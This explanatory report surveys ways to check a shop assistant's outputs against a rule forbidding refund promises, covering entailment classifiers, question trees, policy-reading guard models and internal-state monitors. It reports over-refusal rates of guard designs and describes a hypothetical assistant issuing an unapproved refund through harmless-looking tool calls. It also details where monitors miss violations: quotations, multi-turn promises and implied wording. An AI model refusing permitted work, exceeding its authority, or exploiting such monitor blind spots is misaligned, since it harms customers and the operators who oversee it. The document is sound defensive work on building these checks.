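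Together these rules raised accuracy on HateCheck by 7.9 points, to 87.3%. On ETHOS they raised it by 10.0 points, to 79.6%, almost matching the 80.0% scored by a BERT classifier trained on ETHOS. The stance rule was the most useful rule on HateCheck, adding 4.6 points, but made no difference on ETHOS. The target rule added 3.3 points on HateCheck and 9.1 on ETHOS.

The results for particular kinds of text are more informative for the refund rule than the totals:

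| Kind of text in HateCheck | One hypothesis | With all the rules | Refund counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncements that quote hate | 0.0% | 100.0% | D |
| Denouncements that refer to hate without quoting it | 0.0% | 8.5% | "Your colleague promised the customer a refund" |
| Negated hateful statements | 33.1% | 38.4% | C |
| Implicit derogation | 89.3% | 76.4% | B |
| Reclaimed slurs | 33.3% | 65.4% | None |
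| Abuse of individuals | 7.7% | 78.5% | None |

The score on quotations rose from 0% to 100%, but every test case denounced the quotation, so a model that always answered "does not support" would also have scored 100%. The score also depended on the wording of the stance hypothesis. "This is for X" scored 50.9%, and "That example is for X" scored 0%. D would test something different, because "Your colleague wrote, X" neither supports nor denounces the promise. Its natural label is neutral, which this method discards.

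The stance rule also misses violations outside the quotation marks. If the assistant writes "You asked, 'Can I have my money back?' Yes, I promise you a refund", the quotation contains no promise, so the rule clears the whole answer. Goldzycher and Schneider tried checking the text outside the quotation as well, but this eliminated the rule's gain on HateCheck, probably because people who denounce hate often use strong negative language.

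None of the rules was designed for negation, and the small gain on negated statements came from the target rule. The check still wrongly flagged more than 60% of those statements, so it could wrongly flag C too.

Implicit derogation is the closest match for B, and the rules raised the share of these cases that the check missed from 10.7% to 23.6%. When each rule was applied alone, the self-reference rule lowered accuracy by 10.0 points and the target rule by 5.0. The researchers suggest that the target rule fails when a text only implies which group it attacks. A refund check could easily fail in the same way. Adding the hypothesis "This text is about a refund" would clear many false alarms, including the delivery message, but it might also clear B, which never mentions a refund.

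Each hypothesis requires another run of the model, and the main hypothesis and four rules use 16 hypotheses in total on HateCheck. Labelling examples can be a better use of effort. A follow-up study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues, 2023), compared the hypotheses with training on English hate speech for detecting hate speech in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. It left out the animal rule because that rule had shown no clear benefit. The remaining rules did better than the English training only when the researchers knew what kinds of text to expect but had no English training data of the same kind. A shop with old customer service messages to label would usually have training data of the same kind.

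### Error rates on chatbot answers

Both HateCheck and ETHOS contain text in the style of social media posts. Luo and Laban (2025), in *DialogGuard*, ran an entailment check on answers written by language models, using the same BART model and a threshold of 0.5. The answers came from a public safety dataset, and people had labelled the kinds of harm in them. Luo and Laban also tested a keyword list and several arrangements of prompted language models. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply these error rates for three of the harms:

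| Harm | Entailment model: missed | Entailment model: false alarms | Keyword list: missed | Keyword list: false alarms | GPT-4o-mini: missed | GPT-4o-mini: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 7% | 56% | 50% | 8% | 18% | 19% |
| Mental manipulation | 2% | 72% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Discrimination | 16% | 33% | 75% | 3% | 1% | 40% |

The keyword list contained only terms that strongly indicated harm, so it raised few false alarms and missed most of the harmful answers. The entailment model instead flagged too much, including more than half of the harmless answers, which no shop would accept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did better overall on privacy and manipulation but still flagged a lot of harmless text.

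Much of the entailment model's poor performance came from its threshold of 0.5. Its AUROC on manipulation was 0.919, so a higher threshold should have brought the false alarm rate far below 72% without missing most of the harm. Raising the threshold would have helped less with privacy violations and discrimination, where the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.839. A shop should therefore set the threshold using its own labelled answers, and set it again whenever it changes the hypothesis.

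Newer entailment models are better than BART, though not by a large margin. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 datasets covering topics, sentiment, intentions and emotions. None of the models received training examples from those datasets. The measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the categories:

| Type of model | Best example | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, older | BART-large, trained on MNLI | 0.51 |
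| Entailment model, newer | DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on five datasets | 0.60 |
| Embedding model | GTE-large | 0.62 |
| Prompted language model, up to 12 billion parameters | Mistral-Nemo | 0.67 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.72 |

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A reranker, built for search engines, scores how relevant a document is to a query. Here the text served as the query and the category descriptions as the documents. The best reranker is more than twenty times the size of a typical entailment model, but a version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.61, slightly above the best entailment model.

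Aarab also trained some entailment models with neutral and contradiction merged into a single "not entailed" label, which made little difference to the average score. Merging the labels is stricter than Goldzycher and Schneider's method because it counts a neutral text as harmless. The benchmark can't show which approach is better for a rule like the shop's, since the task was to choose the best of several categories, never to determine whether any applied.

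### Negation in newer models

According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), earlier studies found that the datasets commonly used to train entailment models contain few negative words, and that removing those words often leaves the correct label unchanged. A model could therefore do well on these datasets while largely ignoring "not".

Some recent general-purpose models have mostly overcome this problem in simple sentences. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false, or cannot be determined. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was nearly perfect when the two sentences described the same event. It was also right 98.9% of the time when only one of the three assumptions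 in the prompt was relevant, so it should have little difficulty with C.

Several models had more trouble recognising that two sentences were about different events. For example, the assumption about PlaceA doesn't determine whether the claim "John visited PlaceB" is true. Of seven models of similar size, three scored above 85% on every test, but the other four scored below 60% on these mismatched events. This is a serious weakness in an output check, because most of what a shop's assistant writes has nothing to do with promising refunds. A model that answers "true" when it should answer "cannot be determined" will flag harmless messages.

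The sentences in this test were short and followed a fixed pattern, and "did not" was the main form of negation. A sentence like "I have not forgotten that we promised you a refund" requires more inference, because it still implies that the promise was made even though "forgotten" is negated.

Larger and newer models can still mishandle negation when the task changes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 40%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. Customers seldom ask such questions, and answering them is different from judging whether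 one text entails another, so the results don't give an error rate for C. They are still a good reason to include many negated sentences when testing a check, even one built on a current model.

### Implicature in newer models

Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, tested models on an implicature that depends on phrasing. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests a less usual method, such as jumping in front of it. They wrote 188 pairs in which the hypothesis described the action as either normal or unusual, and counted a model as correct if it labelled the pair according to the implicature.

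| Model and instructions | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0% |
| BART-large | 0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.7% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, asked for a label | 0% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, asked to reason first | 21.8% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, told the principle and given examples | 100% |

DeBERTa labelled all 188 pairs neutral, and so did Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, when asked only for a label. Neutral is correct under the strict definition of entailment, because "Larry stopped the car, but in an unusual way" is not a contradiction. The human evidence for the implicature is also weaker than the test's labels suggest. In the experiments the labels are based on, people described direct causes with the simple form about 58% of the time and with the longer form about 38% of the time.

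The difference between the three sets of instructions matters more for an output check. Gemini followed the strict definition until the researchers told it which kind of inference to make, and then it made that inference in every case. The instructions included the Larry examples, so the model may partly have been applying their pattern, although its written reasoning varied with the verb and the situation.

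A shop could do something similar for B by stating in the prompt that money returning to a customer's card normally means a refund, and that an unqualified assurance from the assistant counts as a promise. The prompt would also need the exception for pending charges. It would then contain definitions, an exception and facts about the order, and the model would be applying a small written policy instead of testing a single hypothesis.

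## Applying a full policy with conditions and exceptions

The refund rule has so far had no exceptions, but few real rules are that simple. A shop whose managers can approve refunds would more likely write "The assistant must not promise a refund unless a manager has approved it". Under that rule, "I promise you a refund of $40" is a violation only if no manager has approved the refund. The check therefore has to both recognise the promise and find out whether a manager approved the refund.

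### Turning a rule into questions

*Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos, 2021) splits a policy into yes/no questions and joins the answers with AND, OR and NOT. A model answers each question about a particular case, and ordinary code computes the result. The model can also answer "not enough information", because case descriptions often leave out something the policy depends on.

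The logic is easy to compute if Yes counts as 1, "not enough information" as ½ and No as 0:

$$a \text{ AND } b = \min(a,b) \qquad a \text{ OR } b = \max(a,b) \qquad \text{NOT } a = 1-a$$

A single No makes an AND false even if every other answer is missing, and a single Yes makes an OR true.

A tree for the refund rule could use five questions:

```
violation = AND
    OR
        Q1: Does the answer state that the customer will get a refund?
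        AND
            Q2: Does it tell the customer that money will come back?
            Q3: Had the shop collected that money?
    Q4: Is the assistant giving this assurance itself?
    NOT
        Q5: Has a manager approved the refund?
```

The OR covers both explicit promises, as in A, and implied ones, as in B. C passes because the answers to Q1 and Q2 are both No. D passes because the assistant is reporting a colleague's promise, so the answer to Q4 is No. Neither result depends on the shop's records.

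For B, "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday", the answer to Q1 is No and the answers to Q2 and Q4 are Yes. The result then depends on what the check knows about the order:

| What the check knows | Q3: collected? | Q5: approved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant's answer | ½ | ½ | ½: not enough information |
| The shop collected the $40 | 1 | ½ | ½: not enough information |
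| The shop collected it and no manager has approved a refund | 1 | 0 | 1: violation |
| The shop collected it and a manager has approved a refund | 1 | 1 | 0: no violation |
| The shop never collected it | 0 | ½ | 0: no violation |

The last row is the pending charge, which the semantic graph wrongly flagged. The tree clears it without any information about a manager. Q3 and Q5 are questions about the shop's records, so a program can look up the answers and leave only the other three to a language model. If the records are unavailable, the tree at least shows which fact is missing, and the shop can hold the message until someone supplies it.

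Saeidi and colleagues tested the method on 133 government policies that the model had not seen in training, such as rules about who can claim a benefit. When a RoBERTa model compared the whole policy with each case, as an entailment model would, its accuracy averaged over the three possible results was 0.44, and guessing would give 0.33. When the same model answered the questions and left the logic to the tree, accuracy rose to 0.69. Its accuracy on individual questions was only 0.68, but a wrong answer often doesn't change the result. Accuracy was lowest, at 0.59, for cases where the correct result was "not enough information".

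Language models have improved much since then, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. A smaller experiment with people may still be relevant. Two volunteers judged 50 cases, first against the whole policy and then by answering its questions. Answering the questions took 27 seconds per case, compared with 39 for the whole policy. The volunteers' agreement also rose from 0.38 to 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement matters for any output check because the shop needs people to label examples before it can measure errors, and a check can't match both labellers when they disagree.

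### Who writes the tree

Experts in that study took an average of 113 seconds to write each tree. The policies were short, with 2.3 questions on average. An organisation with hundreds of longer rules might prefer to automate the work.

In *Policy Compliance Detection via Expression Tree Inference*, Kotonya, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) trained one model to draft the questions and another to join them into a logical expression. As the second model writes, a program blocks any symbol that would make the expression invalid. After "Q0 AND", for example, the model can write another question, NOT or an opening bracket, but not OR. The finished expression is always valid, though it may still misrepresent the policy.

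When the second model received the experts' questions, 63% of its trees were logically equivalent to the experts' trees. With both steps automated, accuracy on actual cases was only 0.47, compared with 0.70 for the experts' trees and 0.44 for the method without a tree. A small mistake in a tree can have a large effect. If a model joined "NOT Q5" to the rest of the refund tree with OR instead of AND, the check would flag every message about an order without a manager's approval, including "Your parcel has arrived".

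Current language models can probably write better trees, and developers can test a tree before using it. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system from Fujitsu that turns a company's guidelines into questions and logical rules. For each rule, the system takes a passage that complies, rewrites it to break the rule, and runs the check on the rewritten passage. If the check misses the violation, a language model revises the question or the logic. A shop should also test its tree on harmless passages, since a tree that flags everything would catch every violation.

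### Guard models that read the policy

Many guard models learn a fixed list of harms during training. A newer kind receives the policy together with the text, so operators can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for checking text against a supplied policy and advises against using them to chat with users. The output check in GOV.UK Chat works similarly but uses a general-purpose model.

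A model can receive a policy and still ignore much of it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking examples that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy. The correct verdict then changes to safe. For example, "I promise you a refund of $40" becomes acceptable if the shop drops its rule against promising refunds. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict 64% of the time, and a version that reasons before answering did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to read policies, did so only 36% of the time. Its accuracy on another set of examples also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers reordered the rules, which should make no difference.

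Their own guard model, LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail), has a fixed procedure:

1. Work out the intent behind the text, including any that a hypothetical question or role-play might disguise.
2. Select the rules that might apply and assess the text against each.
3. Give a verdict with the numbers of any broken rules, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

For B, the first step should establish that the assistant is assuring a customer that they will get their money back. The second should identify the refund rule, and the third should give that rule's number.

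Writing out the first two steps would be slow, so LPG performs them without words. A language model normally writes a word, reads it back and chooses the next one. LPG instead feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as its next input. It does this four times for the intent and six times for the rules, then writes only the verdict. Training pushed these internal states towards those of a second model that wrote out its reasoning in full.

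LPG took 0.75 seconds per example on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. LPG's accuracy was 96.9% on one set of examples, but it had trained on similar data. On a harder set with shuffled and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, barely ahead of DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Without the ten silent steps, it scored 68.1%. Writing out the reasoning scored about one point higher than LPG but took almost five times as long.

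Two unrelated systems from 2026 are both called AdaGuard. The first, from *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), was developed at two Chinese universities and checks records of what AI agents have done. It writes an analysis and then lists the broken rules, or "NR" if there are none. Its training data includes pairs in which the agent does the same thing under two different policies, and pairs in which the agent behaves differently under the same policy. Either change can reverse the correct verdict, so the model cannot do well by learning that certain actions are always wrong.

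Feng and colleagues compared their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, with GPT-5.2 on their own test set and on DynaBench, which other researchers had made. Their published precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Test set | Model | Violations missed | Harmless cases flagged | Exact set of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | AdaGuard-8B | 17.8% | 3.2% | 77.1% |
| Their own | GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 41.6% | 52.7% |
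| DynaBench | AdaGuard-8B | 25.1% | 21.4% | 70.7% |
| DynaBench | GPT-5.2 | 25.1% | 9.1% | 82.9% |

On data like its training data, AdaGuard-8B raised far fewer false alarms than the other model. On DynaBench, it missed the same share of violations but raised more than twice as many false alarms. A shop that trains a small guard on its own messages might get results like those in the first two rows, but it should expect to retrain the guard when its products or policies change much.

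The second system comes from the American bank Capital One. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, built it to check users' messages, though the design could apply to outputs as well. It gives a separate verdict for each policy and writes out its reasoning only for policies that it predicts will be difficult. These are the results for a model built on Google's Gemma4-E4B:

| Reasoning | Average F1 on all tests | F1 on unfamiliar policies | Seconds per message | Tokens written |
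|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.3% | 86.6% | 2.6 | 116 |
| Only when it predicts difficulty | 90.3% | 88.2% | 7.5 | 669 |
| Always | 89.7% | 88.2% | 11.6 | 1,069 |

Reasoning only on the difficult policies was as accurate as always reasoning and took about a third less time, but the fastest setting scored only one point lower on average. Late in training, the researchers compared the model's verdicts with and without reasoning on the policies it had chosen to reason about. Reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%.

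### SafePyramid

Zhang, He and colleagues (June 2026) created the benchmark *SafePyramid* to test whether models can apply a long policy with exceptions. They wrote 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot on subjects such as fraud and privacy. They gave each conversation three policies of increasing difficulty, 3,000 in all, and asked models to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

The easiest policies average 16 rules, and each rule stands alone. Some concern the same topic as the conversation but do not apply to it. The next level averages 29 rules and adds exceptions and extra conditions. For example, a manager's approval might waive the refund rule but require the assistant to state who approved the payment. The hardest level averages 33 rules and rewrites everything in invented terms that the policy defines, such as "Shielded Advisory Scope". A model must rely on these definitions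 instead of prior knowledge of safety rules.

These are the percentages of cases in which selected models listed exactly the right set of rules:

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
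| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The scores exclude cases in which a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the time, so an output check would need a fallback for refusals. Better models have come out since and would probably score higher than those in the table, but nobody appears to have published SafePyramid scores for them.

The scores look worse than they would if the model only had to give a safe/unsafe verdict on the same conversations. In one case the chatbot had broken rules 1, 4, 5, 8, 11 and 13, and GPT-5.5 listed 1, 4, 8, 11, 12 and 13. It named five of the six broken rules, enough for a correct "unsafe" verdict, but scored zero because it missed rule 5 and added rule 12. If a model judges each of $K$ rules correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right with probability $p^K$. GPT-5.5's three scores then correspond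 to judging roughly 96%, 96% and 94% of individual rules correctly. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that longer policies explain much of the drop between the first two levels.

Zhang and colleagues also report more lenient scores. If the broken rules form a set $G$, a model passes at threshold $\tau$ when

$$\max(\text{rules wrongly added},\ \text{rules missed}) \le \lfloor (1-\tau)\,|G| \rfloor$$

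At a threshold of 0.8, a model can add one rule and miss one and still pass when the chatbot has broken between five and nine rules. GPT-5.5 passes 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% of the time on the three levels. The researchers' main measure, the rule matching rate, averages the pass rates at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

Errors in the answer key could also lower the exact scores. Three language models voted on the label for each rule, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. If 1% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, about 15% of the 16-rule policies and 28% of the 33-rule ones would contain at least one wrong label. Zhang and colleagues did not test how well people do on this task.

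A shop applying the refund rule mainly needs to know whether to block the message, so a safe/unsafe verdict may be enough. SafePyramid is less informative about that decision because its conversations break between five and seven rules on average, and so give little indication of how often a model would flag one that breaks none.

### Keyword errors in large models

In that example, GPT-5.5 wrongly listed rule 12, which told the chatbot not to suggest that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing enough of a paper. The chatbot had written that "some might argue" a large contribution deserves credit, but that most academic guidelines don't allow an AI to be a co-author. GPT-5.5 matched the words about a large portion of text deserving credit, but missed that the chatbot had attributed the claim to other people, as D does, and then rejected it.

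Zhang and colleagues call this surface-cue matching. In a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on rules that the conversation clearly settled, 54% had this cause. They found related mistakes with other kinds of rule:

- One rule prohibited giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data. GPT-5.5 flagged the vague advice to "delete it after the event, perhaps", ignoring the word "exact" in the rule. Dropping a qualifier like this caused 58% of the sampled errors on rules that matched the topic but did not apply.
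- One exception applied only if the user was asking *exclusively* about an ethical question. GPT-5.5 applied it because one message was about ethics, although the user had also asked for practical criteria. Applying an exception when its condition was not met caused 43% of the sampled errors on exceptions.

A keyword filter makes the same kinds of mistake, but these percentages are shares of GPT-5.5's errors, not of all its judgments. A filter for "promise" and "refund" flags C and D every time, whereas GPT-5.5 seems to judge roughly 96% of SafePyramid's ordinary rules correctly. The researchers also filled the policies with near misses to provoke such errors. A shop should therefore expect a large model to handle C and D most of the time, but its tests should include quotations and near misses as well as negated sentences.

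The invented terms caused a different error. GPT-5.5 listed the extra conditions as broken rules, instead of listing only the rules they modified, in 2% of cases at the middle level and 26% at the hardest. This error lowers the exact-set score but often would not change a decision to block a message.

### Do capable models need the analysis spelled out?

Questions and trees may seem unnecessary if a model can read a policy and apply it, and SafePyramid offers some support for this view. SafePyramid includes a second test in which models judged one rule at a time, with any exceptions and conditions that affected the rule listed with it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's average rule matching rate rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%.

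GPT-5.5's average conceals a large gain and a loss:

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |

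GPT-5.5 did better when it saw the whole policy if the rules were independent. When the rules had exceptions, it did 13 points better seeing one rule at a time, probably because someone had already matched the exceptions to their rules. A question tree also sets out which exceptions belong to which rules. So the claim that models do better with the whole policy holds fairly well for a flat list of rules, such as the one in GOV.UK Chat, but not for a policy with many exceptions.

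A capable model can also do more of the analysis itself. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest made little difference to its score when the rules were independent, but added 5.5 points when they had exceptions and 14.5 when they used invented terms. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a tool that lets it work in several steps, raised its score on rules with exceptions from 52.6% to 62.0% on a smaller sample.

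Malik and colleagues compared the two approaches by using GPT-4.1 to check five non-disclosure agreements against 95 actual company guidelines. Given each guideline and the contract, the model was right 75.8% of the time, worse than the 86.5% it would have scored by approving everything. When the model answered small questions and a logic program made the decision, accuracy rose to 93.4%. Some of that gain came from better wording, because adding a clarified version of each guideline to the prompt raised accuracy to about 84% without the logic program.

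GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and stronger models need less help from the explicit method. On a subset of 40 guidelines, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.0% with only the original text, close to the 87.1% that PolicyGuard achieved with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The explicit method still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin than in the main result.

Explicit logic can also make a check too strict. Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard, which uses a logic program to make the decision, with a language model that judged each answer directly. PL-Guard let through harmful answers to 0.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 6.0% for the direct judge. But it caused unnecessary refusals on 14.4% of safe prompts, compared with 5.2%. Across their 450 prompts, PL-Guard let through 11 fewer harmful answers and caused 23 more unnecessary refusals, so a shop could reasonably choose either method.

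### Cost, consistency and inspection

Judging rules separately is expensive. A policy with 29 rules needs 29 model calls per answer instead of one, although the calls can run at the same time. The cost also depends on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the cheapest of the ten general-purpose models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and its average rule matching rate on SafePyramid was 49.6%, less than five points below GPT-5.5's. A single refund rule costs much less to check, because one call can answer Q1, Q2 and Q4 together and the other two answers come from a database.

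Explicit logic gives more consistent decisions than asking the model for a verdict. When Malik and colleagues repeated every check ten times, PolicyGuard gave the same decision all ten times in 97.0% of cases. The share of cases it decided correctly every time was only 1.3 points below its single-run accuracy, compared with a drop of 7 to 9 points for the methods that asked for a verdict. PolicyGuard's decisions can still vary because the model may answer the small questions differently each time, but the logic that combines those answers is fixed.

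*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with exceptions to exceptions. A shop might write that the assistant must not promise a refund unless a manager has approved it, and that even with approval it must not promise one for a final-sale item. In the tree, Q5 would become "Q5 AND NOT Q6", where Q6 is "Was the item a final sale?"

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly applied a set of invented spacecraft rules in 61 of 68 cases. It wrongly rejected the other seven, and rejected them again in all 70 repeat attempts. A revised prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrong rejections to four but introduced 20 wrong approvals. By April, the error rate with the original prompt had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name and version had not changed. GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance rules rose from 96.6% to 100% over the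 same period.

Those changes were improvements, but an unannounced change could also make a check worse. Simpson and colleagues, who work for the rule-engine maker Aethis, argue that companies should run fixed rules in such an engine instead. Their engine got every case right in their own benchmark, but they acknowledge that this is because it executes the written rules exactly. GPT-5.4 matched it on 20 especially difficult insurance cases. A shop that uses a model to apply its policy can partly protect itself against unannounced changes by rerunning its labelled messages every week.

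The methods also differ in what staff can see when a decision looks wrong. LPG gives the number of the broken rule, so staff can find the relevant sentence in the policy, but its analysis of intent and rules is a set of numerical values that people can't interpret. Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard writes an explanation, but its training rewarded correct verdicts and did not check whether the explanations were true. A plausible explanation may therefore have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

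The question tree lets staff see every answer and rerun the logic themselves. If the check passes B for an order with no approval, they might find that the model answered No to Q2 because B doesn't identify who is returning the money. They could then reword the question and run the check again. The tree doesn't make the model's answers more likely to be right, and a wrong answer will keep leading to the wrong decision until someone notices the mistake.

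## Actions implied across a conversation or a series of steps

A check can catch the implied refund in "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday" because the message mentions the money, the card and the day. "Yes, go ahead" could approve a refund, a delivery slot or a change of colour, so a check needs the question before it to identify which. A similar problem arises when an assistant takes actions as well as writing messages, because several steps that each look harmless can add up to a refund.

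### A promise over three turns

Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "The kettle cost $40, and you paid with the card ending in 1881." The customer replies, "It arrived cracked. Can you put that back on it by Friday?" The assistant answers, "Yes, it will be there."

Neither of the assistant's messages breaks the refund rule by itself. The first gives two facts about an order, and the second could just as well be about a parcel. To find the promise, a check has to make these links:

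| Words | What they stand for |
|---|---|
| "that", in the customer's question | The $40 in the assistant's first message |
| "on it", in the customer's question | On the card in the assistant's first message |
| "Yes" | Agreement to put the money back by Friday |
| "it" and "there", in the assistant's answer | The $40 and the card |

With the links filled in, the answer becomes "The $40 will be back on the card ending in 1881 by Friday", which is B with a card number. The question tree then applies, including its questions about the order record and the manager's approval.

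The word "it" refers in turn to the kettle, the card and the money. If a program took the last "it" to mean the kettle, the program would rewrite the answer as "Yes, the kettle will be there", and the check would pass the rewritten answer.

Rewriting the last message this way lets a shop keep a check designed for single messages, and staff can read the rewritten sentence when a decision looks wrong. Giving the check the whole conversation instead avoids committing to one reading of each pronoun, but the check then has to find a short promise in a much longer text.

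### Implied harm in long inputs

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) studied how well Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B find harmful sentences among harmless ones. They drew sentences at random from existing datasets of hateful, offensive and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked each model to list the harmful ones. Most inputs had between 600 and 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

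All three recognised explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm. The size of the gap is clearest in a preliminary test on single sentences. These are the results for offensive language, with the false alarms worked out from the published recall and the share of sentences flagged:

| Model | Explicit harm missed | Implicit harm missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 19% | 58% |
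| Mistral-7B | 10% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 41% | 31% |

Each model missed about three times as much implicit harm as explicit harm, and the models that missed less also flagged more harmless text.

To test the effect of position, Ghorbanpour and Fraser put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token input. The models generally found them most reliably at the beginning and least reliably at the end, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets. Adding harmless sentences around a fixed number of harmful ones lowered both recall and precision. The models still estimated roughly how many harmful sentences there were but often picked the wrong ones.

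Longer inputs had one advantage. When only 5% or 10% of the sentences were harmful, Llama-3 balanced false alarms and misses on hateful and offensive language slightly better than when it judged each sentence separately and flagged far too many.

The assistant's newest message comes at the end of a conversation, where these models did worst. A shop could put that message at the top of the check's prompt, with the earlier conversation below it as background. But the sentences in this study were unrelated, so it tested only how well small models search a long text. Larger current models probably search better, but the shop would need its own long conversations to test how well they link an answer to its question.

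### Reading the model's internal states

The model that writes "Yes, it will be there" has already processed the whole conversation. *AERIC* takes advantage of this. Its monitor, which scored slightly higher than small guard models on implied harm, reads the internal states that the model computes while it writes. It calculates three scores at each token $t$:

- **Future hazard**, $f_t$, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin.
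- **Support**, $c_t$, estimates whether the answer is safe and helpful. It counts against an alarm, because a good answer about a distressing subject can otherwise look dangerous.
- **Drift**, $r_t$, compares the current state with the state after the user's message. Its training used pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same message, so it measures whether this answer is moving in the unsafe direction.

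The monitor combines the scores and smooths the result:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the support and drift scores. The monitor raises an alarm when $m_t$ reaches a threshold. Each new token contributes only 30% of $m_t$, so a single unusual token is less likely to trigger the alarm. The three scores use only 387 trained parameters in total.

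Adding the scores one at a time shows how much each contributes. These are the AUROCs when the monitor reads the states of Qwen3-8B:

| Scores used | DiaSafety (dialogue) | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Future hazard | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Future hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.858 |

The support score made by far the largest difference on advice. The drift score, the component that depends most directly on the user's message, added only about 0.015 on each set. The full monitor's lead over the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both sets.

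A separate test used 320 harmful requests to measure how early the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of safe examples in other data would trigger it. Within 64 tokens, the monitor had flagged 64% of Qwen3-8B's answers, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B had flagged 11%. For answers from Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 47% and 33%.

These numbers need some caution because the test counted every alarm as a success, even when the model might have been refusing the request. Also, about 90% of the alarms on Qwen3-8B's answers came within the first eight tokens, so the monitor may have been responding mainly to the request.

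A shop would have to train such a monitor on refund promises rather than general harm. The shop would also need access to the model's internal states, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

### A refund over three tool calls

Many assistants can use tools, which are programs that look things up or carry out actions. Such an assistant could issue a refund without ever promising one, so the shop might extend its rule to "the assistant must not promise or issue a refund unless a manager has approved it". Suppose no manager has approved one, and the assistant makes these calls:

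| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_payment(order 5512)` | $40, card ending in 1881 |
| `draft_transfer($40, card ending in 1881)` | Draft T7 |
| `send(T7)` | Sent |

The first call only reads a record. The second prepares a transfer, which could be a payment to a supplier. The third moves the money, but by itself it is as uninformative as the reply "Yes, go ahead".

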